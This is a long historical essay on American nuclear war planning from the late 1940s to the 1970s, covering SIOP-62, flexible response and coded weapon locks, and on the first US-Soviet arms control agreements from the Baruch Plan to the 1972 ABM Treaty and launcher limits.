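The first war plans reflected little of Bernard Brodie's argument that the purpose of armed forces was now to avert war. A plan of May 1948 called for dropping 50 atomic bombs, roughly the whole stockpile, on 20 Soviet cities. Truman disliked it and asked for a plan without atomic bombs, but his secretary of defense stopped that work during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a larger attack, on 70 cities. The committee concluded that the attack would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe or by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the military chiefs responded by asking for more bombs.

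### Massive retaliation and the bomber force

Massive retaliation entered the war plans almost at once, because the planners were already preparing for it. In October 1953, three months before Dulles's speech, Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the Air Force's long-range bombers, already had the forces. *SAC Briefing* (1954), a record from that March, lists 1,008 bomber crews ready for duty. In December 1954, NATO approved plans that relied on early nuclear use.

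Dulles had threatened punishment after an attack, but the Air Force meant to use those bombers differently. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, said in February 1954 that the United States could now "aim directly to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, SAC's first priority was to strike the enemy's atomic forces, its second was to slow the Soviet army, and its third was to attack the resources that sustained the war. Bombers can destroy enemy aircraft only before those aircraft take off, so the first priority made most sense if the Americans struck first.

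General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command from 1948 to mid-1957, told his commanders in January 1956 that the Air Force had to win any war "no matter how it starts or how hollow the victory might be", according to Clodfelter's *Solidifying the Foundation*.

In 1957, Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, was helping to lead a committee that Eisenhower had set up to study how the country could survive a nuclear attack. He found that SAC's bombers could not take off within the warning time they were likely to have. Sprague later told the writer Fred Kaplan that LeMay was not worried, because LeMay said American reconnaissance aircraft would see the Soviet Union preparing an attack and he would destroy the Soviet bombers before they left the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy.

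Sprague recounted the exchange from memory many years later, and LeMay had handed SAC to General Thomas Power that summer, so it is weak evidence of what SAC would have done in a crisis. There is better evidence for the vulnerability that prompted the exchange. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Sprague recalled spending fifteen minutes telling Eisenhower that SAC could not retaliate if it had only tactical warning, meaning notice of an attack already under way. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, was in the room, and nobody commented or asked a question. Brodie had made the survival of the retaliatory force a condition of deterrence eleven years earlier, and Sprague was telling the president that the American force did not meet it.

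### The plan for everything at once

By the late 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force all had nuclear weapons, and regional commanders often planned to bomb the same targets. Twining, by now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single plan in August 1959. The result was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense approved it in December 1960 and put it into effect the following April.

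*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses declassified papers to show how Eisenhower came to accept a plan he disliked. In November 1958 a study group briefed him on a retaliatory attack that would put one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower said there was a limit to the devastation human beings could endure, and he later ordered a comparison of smaller sets of targets. The officers who made it recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets as the only one that would allow the United States to "prevail". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, noted that prevailing in this sense meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese, which he thought appalling. Eisenhower was troubled too, but he approved the recommendation in February 1960.

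The damage requirements then determined the size of the attack. Planners wanted a 90 percent probability of severe damage to the most important military targets. If each weapon had, for illustration, a 60 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target, two weapons would give an 84 percent chance of success, three about 94 percent and four about 97 percent. Planners who wanted 90 percent would therefore have to assign three weapons to each target, and all three would explode there if every bomber got through. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the historian David Rosenberg found evidence that the planners sought as much as 97 percent for the first 200 targets. Their standard for damage was also high. Burr calculates that they would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had wrecked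 with one 22-kiloton weapon.

In September 1961 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed President Kennedy on the finished plan. The briefing text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), explains how planners reduced a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and covered them with 1,060 aiming points. The forces on alert could launch 1,685 weapons immediately. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the United States could launch 3,267, or about three for every aiming point. Burr counts at least 130 cities among the targets.

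The plan had fourteen options, but they gave the president little choice about whom to attack. They differed mainly in how many bombers and missiles would be launched, which depended on how long crews had had to prepare. He could strike first or in retaliation, and could spare some targets in Eastern Europe. Kennedy could also have ordered the bombers to leave cities alone, but the briefing warned of "grave risks" in carrying out only part of a plan "designed for execution as a whole". The plan put all the communist countries on one target list, whether or not they had joined the war, so a crisis over Berlin could have led to the destruction of China. The commandant of the Marine Corps had objected to the single list.

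Estimates of the deaths vary. Unredacted reports 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. Kaplan, drawing on Navy papers, put Soviet and Chinese deaths at 175 million from the alert force alone and 285 million from the full attack. The toll would probably have been higher than the planners calculated, because they concentrated on blast and largely ignored the fires.

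Eisenhower said his first report on SIOP-62 frightened the devil out of him. He had approved the plan's general aim and let officers work out the rest, and the Joint Chiefs had only a few weeks at the end of 1960 to review the completed plan. Unlike LeMay's remark to Sprague, which was one man's defiance of policy, SIOP-62 departed from a strategy of deterrence through official channels. It included an option to attack first if the president believed a Soviet attack was coming.

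### How the services filtered ideas

Each service favored the theory that called for its own weapons. In 1949 the Navy attacked the Air Force's plans, and admirals told Congress that bombing cities was immoral and would not win a war. Ten years later the Navy was about to receive its Polaris missiles, which would be safe in submarines but were too inaccurate to hit well-protected weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, now argued for a limited force that could survive an attack and destroy the Soviet government's control centers, industry and cities. He had good reasons, since many Soviet missile sites and airfields would be empty by the time the United States retaliated, but his theory also gave the main role to the Navy's submarines. When the Navy later acquired the Trident D-5, a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy protected missiles, it accepted that mission too.

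The Air Force wanted bombers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, LeMay dismissed intercontinental missiles as "political and psychological weapons" and wanted to spend the money on helping bombers get through Soviet defenses. General Thomas White, then the Air Force's vice chief, made the missile its top research priority in May 1954 over LeMay's objection. Even then, the Air Force resisted paying to shelter the missiles, as it had with bombers. Its first Atlas missiles stood above ground in 1959 with little protection. Shelters are most useful to a force that expects to be hit first, and an officer who expects to strike first will want to spend the money on more missiles instead. In 1962 the Air Force began deploying Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that it could keep ready in a simple underground silo. Competition from Polaris probably encouraged this change, because the Air Force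 could no longer claim the retaliatory mission with weapons that one surprise attack might destroy.

Control of the planning staff mattered as much as the theory. The Air Force wanted SAC to write the integrated plan and cited SAC's powerful computers. Burke warned Eisenhower in August 1960 that the Joint Chiefs would find it hard to review target lists drawn up elsewhere, but Eisenhower gave the job to SAC's commander. In October a Navy investigation found that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of the targeting work. By then officers from all the services were working on the plan at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska.

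### The slow arrival of choices

William Kaufmann argued in 1954 that a threat should be proportionate to the offense. He was advising the Pentagon when Robert McNamara became Kennedy's secretary of defense in 1961 and asked for a less rigid plan than SIOP-62. The Berlin crisis that summer made the request urgent. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum for Kennedy's military adviser, summarizes an alternative by the White House economist Carl Kaysen, a small surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. It would have killed far fewer people than SIOP-62, but it was still a first strike. This shows how hard it was to devise a limited option that did not give an opponent reason to fire early.

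McNamara presented the new thinking in a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962, saying that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and try to spare its cities. The revised war plan, SIOP-63, took effect that August, according to a note with Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). It let the president hold back attacks on some targets and included options to strike only military targets. But each option was still enormous, and Burr quotes an insider who called them "five choices for massive retaliation". He nevertheless believes, in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, that SIOP-63 had a major influence on later American nuclear strategy.

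From the mid-1960s, McNamara shifted his public emphasis to "assured destruction", the ability to absorb an attack and then destroy about a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This gave him a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy and for refusing the Air Force's larger requests. But most of the targets on the target list remained military. American strategy seemed from the speeches to have reversed twice in five years, but the officers in Nebraska kept revising much the same plan.

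The NATO allies took longer to persuade. In May 1962 McNamara proposed that the alliance be able to resist a conventional attack without immediately using nuclear weapons. Many European leaders feared that this would make war look less dangerous to Moscow and leave Europe as the battlefield. They also had to pay for the extra troops. France, the firmest opponent, left NATO's military command in 1966, and the remaining members approved "flexible response" in December 1967 and issued the final document in January 1968. Under this strategy, NATO would first try to defend itself at the level the attacker had chosen, then escalate deliberately, with a general nuclear attack as the last resort. The members could agree partly because the document did not specify when they would first use nuclear weapons. The strategy was still settled by the test used here, because it guided the alliance's forces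 for more than twenty years, through many changes of government.

American presidents still lacked a small nuclear option they might plausibly use. In January 1974 James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, announced that planners would prepare limited strikes, so that a president could respond to an attack without destroying the Soviet Union and inviting the same in return. Critics worried that smaller options would make nuclear war easier to start, while supporters thought it was more dangerous to rely on a threat nobody believed. According to Burr, the structure of the attack options did not fundamentally change until the late 1970s, after pressure from the Nixon and Carter administrations. That was more than twenty years after Kaufmann's essay. Even the newer options would have killed huge numbers of civilians through fallout.

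### Locks on the weapons

Engineers, unlike the planners, had to make sure that a weapon never exploded by accident or without permission, yet always worked when the president ordered its use.

Protection against accidents depends on the design of the weapon. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps to arm, and a single low-voltage switch helped prevent a nuclear explosion. Designers later isolated the electrical parts that set off the bomb so that only a distinctive signal could reach them. They also made sure that a fire would disable the circuit before it could cause a detonation. The first bombs with this full system entered production in the late 1970s.

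A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's arming system, meant to prevent unauthorized use. A crew cannot arm the weapon without the code, which higher authorities keep and send with an order to use the weapon. Later versions shut down after too many wrong attempts.

Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND recommended coded locks in 1958. Members of Congress took up the issue after visiting NATO bases in late 1960, where they saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs with very little to stop the allies from using them. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and technicians began fitting them within months. The electrical locks restored some of the physical control that civilians had lost when the bombs left the commission's vaults. Fitting the rest of the arsenal took longer. In 1974 Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still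 had no coded locks, and technicians did not finish fitting them until about 1976. SAC had worried that a lost code or a broken communications link would stop it from retaliating. The Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War and relied on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

The United States also wanted Soviet weapons to be under firm control, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when governments share such technology with rivals and finds that this depends heavily on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech or a conversation.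 Sharing more advanced safety systems requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, which could expose the design of the weapons, so it depends on trust built up between their scientists.

One argument against sharing even a simple lock is that a government confident in its controls may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them on alert, as the United States did with its bombs in Europe. The Soviet Union developed coded controls, but it had its own reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons, and it is hard to know how much the American disclosures contributed.

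The table measures each lag from the first clear statement of an idea to a step that put it into effect. It gives four end dates for proportionate response, because the idea was adopted at different times in a speech, an alliance document and a war plan.

| Idea and its date | Step toward adoption | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody of the bomb, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 |
| A retaliatory force that survives attack, 1946 | First Polaris patrol, 1960 | 14 |
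| Response in proportion to the offense, 1954 | McNamara's Michigan speech and SIOP-63, 1962 | 8 |
| | NATO's flexible response, 1967–68 | 13–14 |
| | Schlesinger's limited options, 1974 | 20 |
| | New structure in the American war plan, late 1970s | about 25 |
| Coded locks, 1958 | Kennedy's order for Europe, 1962 | 4 |
| | All short-range weapons, about 1976 | 18 |

### How much did the theory matter?

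Measuring these lags assumes that governments eventually did what the theorists recommended. In his 2018 essay *Beyond Deterrence*, Gavin doubts that American governments did. He grants that deterrence theory was right about the most important thing, because great powers no longer fight wars of conquest against one another. But the main benefit of deterrence is protection from invasion, which the United States hardly needed. Yet it built some of the largest and most sophisticated nuclear forces, planned to use them early, and worked hard to keep even its friends from getting their own.

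Gavin's best evidence comes from the 1970s. After signing the arms limits of 1972, the United States spent hundreds of billions of dollars on faster, stealthier and more accurate weapons and on supporting systems, including ways to track Soviet submarines. If each side's safety depended on the other's ability to retaliate, the United States should have stopped trying to threaten Soviet forces once it had signed. Gavin's explanation is that American leaders also wanted their weapons to defend distant allies, and to reassure those allies enough that they would not build bombs of their own. He admits that his framework is rough and that plenty of American behavior contradicts it.

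*Rethinking the Bomb* separates the history of strategic ideas from three other histories: what officials said in public, what the armed forces planned and built, and what each president privately intended. Gavin considers the presidential history the most important and the hardest to recover. McNamara once told Rosenberg that the president alone determines how a nuclear war would be fought. The president alone could give the order to begin, but in 1961 Kennedy would have had few choices about how to fight beyond those his planners had prepared.

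The main reply is that theory can shape an arsenal without controlling every target. *A Primer on U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (Kunsman and Lawson, 2001) quotes the strategist Keith Payne, who holds that postwar deterrence theory "significantly determined" which forces the United States bought and which arms control policies it pursued. Payne has long criticized that theory, so he has little reason to exaggerate its influence. McNamara's limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles supports Payne's claim, since some Air Force leaders wanted several thousand, although McNamara also had to choose a number that Congress would accept. The claim is weaker than it sounds, however, because Payne counts both minimum deterrence and preparations for fighting a nuclear war as versions of the same theory, and almost any arsenal would fit one or the other.

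Schlesinger offered a better answer to Gavin's evidence. He thought the distinction between deterring a war and being able to fight one was "bogus", because an opponent will believe a threat only if carrying it out makes military sense. On this view, accurate weapons were part of deterrence, particularly of attacks on allies the United States had promised to defend. This explains some of the spending after 1972, but not SIOP-62, which was so destructive that carrying it out made little sense in most of the crises a president might have faced.

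Payne's account is that American nuclear strategy matured in the 1960s, when submarines and silos gave the country a force that could survive an attack, and that the 1972 agreements confirmed it. Gavin's is that the textbook strategy never fully became American policy, so there is no date at which it matured. The evidence best supports separate dates for the force and the war plans. The United States had a dependable second-strike force by the mid-1960s, about 20 years after the first test. It did not fundamentally change its war plans until the late 1970s, more than 30 years after the test, and its leaders kept seeking an advantage over the Soviet Union after that.

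## How nuclear rivals reached their first agreements

The United States could fit locks to its weapons and rewrite its war plans on its own, but an agreement needed Soviet consent. The first attempt to get that consent, in 1946, failed within months.

### The plan to own every uranium mine

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control atomic energy. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer did most of the work and finished in March. Bombs and power stations start from the same mines and refined metal, so inspectors would have to tell lawful work from unlawful work in every plant, and the consultants did not believe inspectors could do this. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run all the dangerous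 stages, from mining to the production of bomb material. A country that mined uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, whatever it meant to do with the metal.

Governments could still run power stations and laboratories, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", a treatment that experts wrongly thought would make it useless for bombs. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single state would end up with most of them if the scheme collapsed. As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, enforcement would rely more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so the plan depended on the Soviet Union taking part.

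Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the proposal in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He left most mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

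*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this sequence a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and laboratories first, and the United States could then withdraw having lost very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

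Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so this plan put the early risk on the Americans, just as Baruch's had put it on the Soviets. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

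### Why it failed, and how it got so far

Stalin had probably decided before the talks began that he would not give up building a bomb. The historian David Holloway notes that Stalin signed the decree for a crash bomb program on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Foreign inspections might have revealed the locations of his plants to American bombers, and he did not want foreigners looking around the Soviet Union anyway. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

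American support was also weak. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army, and few worried much about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium it needed to catch up quickly. The negotiators meanwhile spent months on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered it almost irrelevant, because war was the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rule.

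Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each probably enough to produce the failure. They put most weight on a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and any inspections the Soviets could tolerate would have missed too much. A deal might have been possible only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died early, or if the two countries had been equally strong and so able to make equal concessions.

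The Baruch Plan's failure is arguably less surprising than how far it got. Less than a year after Hiroshima, official American policy was to give an international body control of nuclear plants inside sovereign countries. The idea gained support because people feared that the next major war would destroy their cities, and the last one had discredited ordinary politics. Governments were already founding new institutions, including the UN, and the atomic scientists lobbied hard. But the support was shallow. Secretary of State James Byrnes took up international control in late 1945 partly because he had found that the bomb gave him no leverage over the Soviets. Baruch lost interest once it was clear that a deal would require American concessions. By the middle of 1946, the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda, so the serious effort lasted less than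 a year.

Much more violent radical ideas also found an audience. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet program before it produced a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, called on the United States to threaten war. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them.

All this comes from one episode, which Zaidi and Dafoe reconstruct mainly from American records because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. The episode is good evidence that a shock can make drastic proposals respectable, but weaker evidence of how long they stay that way, because relations between the two countries were getting worse for many other reasons.

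### Learning separately

No comparable plan had a chance for years afterward, but the two governments' beliefs slowly changed. Nye calls this learning, meaning that new knowledge changes how a government defines its interests. In his account, each side learned similar lessons from its own weapons tests and accidents before the two cooperated on anything. Khrushchev recalled that after he became party leader and heard the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that nobody could ever use them.

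*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) divides the two countries' nuclear relationship into five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. The two sides learned faster in some areas than in others. By the early 1960s they had tacit rules against fighting each other directly or using nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s they found a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb, but they did not agree on limits to their own arsenals until the 1970s.

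The Soviet Union and the United States took a while to learn about the spread of the bomb because each first had to see its own nuclear exports lead to bad results. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb program until 1959, and China, a former ally, then became a nuclear-armed rival. The United States promoted civilian reactors abroad, which helped India get the materials for its nuclear explosion in 1974.

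Armies and foreign ministries also learned at different speeds. Early in the strategic arms talks, Soviet officers complained that the Americans were discussing sensitive military information in front of the Soviet delegation's own civilian members.

Nye's theory explains why an idea could be widely known for years without producing a treaty. Its weakness is that learning is hard to tell apart from a change in circumstances. The Soviet Union, for example, accepted limits on long-range missiles after it had caught up with the United States. Soviet leaders may have come to value stability, or they may have no longer needed to build so fast.

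### How experts carried the ideas

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives a much larger role in these agreements to an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same kind of policy. American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, had worked out the theory of arms control by about 1960. The Kennedy administration brought some of them into government and based its negotiations on their ideas. Members of this community also took the ideas to the Soviets in person. They did so at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides since 1957, and in a smaller study group around the Harvard chemist Paul Doty that met for ten years from 1965.

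Adler's main case is missile defense, where experts concluded, against common sense, that two rivals might both be safer if neither had a defense. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them builds a defense that can stop 100. The defense is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the defense might stop the 100 that are left. The owner therefore has a reason to attack in a crisis, and its rival has a reason to fire early or to build many more missiles.

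Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. It did not persuade the Soviet government, which paraded what looked like a new interceptor missile through Moscow that November. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defenses would fuel the arms race. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that protecting his people could do harm. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defenses.

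Adler thinks this sequence is hard to explain by the balance of power alone. But he also lists other reasons the Soviet leaders had for signing. They thought the Americans were ahead in the technology, and they wanted to save money and make their new equality with the United States official. Those reasons could explain a deal around 1972 without any help from Pugwash, but they explain its contents less well. A government that only wanted to save money and confirm its equality could have asked for equal defenses, but the idea of nearly abolishing them came from the experts.

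### A weak agency, 1957

The first nuclear institution that both the United States and the Soviet Union joined was modest. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed an international agency to help countries use atomic energy peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in July 1957. Neither side would hand its nuclear industry to an outside body, which had also defeated Baruch's plan, so the IAEA was designed to own almost nothing. It promoted reactors and checked that countries receiving its help did not divert the material to weapons, but it left the superpowers' own weapons plants alone.

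Nye explained the American thinking in a 1987 interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. The United States hoped that countries receiving its civilian nuclear technology would agree to use it only for peace, and that its exports would give it leverage to enforce those agreements. Soviet officials had objected early on, correctly, that reactors produce plutonium and that exporting them might spread the means to make bombs, but they joined anyway.

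### The test ban and the Cuban missile crisis

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed that a network of some 170 listening posts could detect most tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks in Geneva that October. Western delegates often expected to convince the Soviets by logical argument, according to a study Adler cites. Then new American data showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and Washington insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three.

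The eventual solution was to leave underground tests out of the ban. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris across borders, so other countries can detect it without entering the tester's territory. Eisenhower had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

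Two months later the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters about a test ban but could not agree on inspections. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, just over nine months after the crisis ended.

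The treaty's main idea had been proposed before the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis may have made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to settle for part of what they wanted. Both had faced the possibility of nuclear war for thirteen days. Nye argues that large organizations often learn in jumps, when a dramatic event gives shape to many smaller experiences, and he sees the crisis as such an event. Kennedy could also defend an agreement more easily in the Senate after standing firm over Cuba, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

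But any of several other changes might have moved Khrushchev to agree. Both countries had completed large test series in 1961 and 1962, so they had less to lose by stopping. Parents in many countries feared fallout in milk. The Soviet quarrel with China was becoming an open break, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow that same July for bitter and fruitless talks.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 was also very dangerous, but it set the test ban back. In the middle of it, the Soviet Union abandoned the testing moratorium and exploded the largest bomb ever built. This suggests that fear of war was not enough to produce agreement. The Cuban missile crisis probably brought the treaty forward, perhaps by years, but it could do so because negotiators had already spent nearly five years finding out which version needed no inspectors.

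The Cuban missile crisis had a clearer effect on communications. In April 1962, before the crisis, the United States had proposed a direct link between the heads of government, but little came of it. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two countries agreed on the hotline, at first a teleprinter circuit, in June 1963, and it began working that August.

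The Cuban missile crisis also encouraged the arms race. Soviet leaders had backed down partly because they had so few missiles that could reach the United States, and they did not want to be in that position again. They increased their intercontinental missiles from a few dozen in 1962 to about 1,500 in 1972. The resulting equality with the United States was one of the conditions for the agreements of 1972, so the crisis contributed to arms control partly by encouraging a huge buildup.

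### Stopping the spread, 1968

At the UN in 1958, Ireland proposed an agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Both superpowers liked the idea but disagreed about West Germany. The United States was considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships crewed by several NATO countries, partly to give the Germans a share in the alliance's weapons. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that permitted the fleet. China's first nuclear test in October 1964 made stopping the spread of the bomb look more urgent, and the Americans let the fleet plan lapse. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of a treaty, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it.

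The superpowers then had to win over the countries that would go without the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, those countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian plants. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty gave an important job to the IAEA, which had been weak when it was founded in 1957. Moscow and Washington found the inspections far easier to accept because their own arsenals were exempt.

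Both agreements of the 1960s fit Nye's advice that rivals should begin with issues where both can gain, particularly where third parties are the problem. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) cites Hedley Bull's less flattering observation that these accords, like the later arms limits, reduced the risk of war in a way that also preserved "the existing distribution of power". China and France noticed this too, and neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

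### Counting missiles from orbit

Before the superpowers could agree to limit their own missiles, each needed to see the other's forces, and the Soviet Union would not let foreigners in. Zaidi and Dafoe identify the same difficulty in the events of 1946. In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed that the two countries photograph each other from aircraft, and Khrushchev called it spying.

The United States photographed Soviet territory without waiting for Soviet permission, first from U-2 spy planes and then, after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, from satellites. In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of film that a satellite had dropped from orbit. That one roll showed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights together. Soviet diplomats complained at the UN that satellite photography was espionage. They dropped the complaint in 1963, after the Soviet Union had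 begun flying its own reconnaissance satellites.

Satellites reduced the secrecy each side had to give up for a treaty, because they collected information without the other side's consent. Inspectors in 1946 would have told the Americans things they did not know about the Soviet Union. By 1970 each side already had pictures of the other's missile fields, so a treaty that relied on those pictures revealed little more.

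The negotiators limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes) instead of missiles or warheads because they could count launchers in photographs. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig, and a missile submarine sits in a shipyard while workers build it. Photographs cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning spy satellites and similar equipment, and not to deliberately hide its forces from them.

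Satellite monitoring worked well enough to catch a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty did not allow one. Washington had no quick way to end the violation, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

### The limits of 1972

President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear forces in January 1964 and talks on missile defense three years later. The two governments planned to announce the start of negotiations in August 1968, but Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia the night before, and the talks did not open until November 1969. After two and a half years of negotiation, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

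The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date and allowed each country two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each. A later protocol cut the limit to one site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements tend to serve several purposes at once, and that this treaty's supporters combined disarmament, stability and advantage. People who wanted fewer weapons could support a near ban on one kind. Schelling's followers believed the treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate. Officials who mainly wanted to compete could accept it because it stopped the Soviet Union from expanding a system already under construction while the Americans worked on better offensive missiles.

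The other document was an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The main obstacle was the difference between the two forces. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more bombers and better technology, so equal numbers would have suited neither. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept this because it was replacing 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three warheads. This raised the number of warheads in those silos to 1,650 without adding launchers, which were all that the agreement restricted.

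Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's idea of arms control well, but that by 1985 he thought the enterprise had "gone off the tracks". The Soviet Union had by then put many warheads on its own larger missiles, which worried the Americans for the next decade.

The table shows how long each agreement took from the first proposal of its kind, rather than from the first bomb.

| Agreement | First proposal | Concluded | Years taken | Position in late 2026 |
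|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3½ | Operating |
| Hotline | United States, April 1962 | June 1963 | 1 | Never cancelled |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nehru, April 1954 | August 1963 | 9 | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, October 1958 | July 1968 | 10 | In force |
| ABM Treaty | Johnson, January 1967 | May 1972 | 5 | United States left in 2002 |
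| Interim limits on launchers | Johnson, January 1964 | May 1972 | 8 | Expired in 1977 |

The test ban came 18 years after the first bomb, but nobody proposed one for the first nine. Limits on launchers took 27 years and were first proposed after 19. For much of that time, the weapons that each agreement covered were still new or did not exist, so slow diplomacy explains only part of the delay.

### How the limits came apart

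The ABM Treaty was the first of the main agreements to end. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave in June 2002, because he wanted defenses against smaller countries such as North Korea. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect but would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2019 the United States also left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying that Russia had broken it by deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this.

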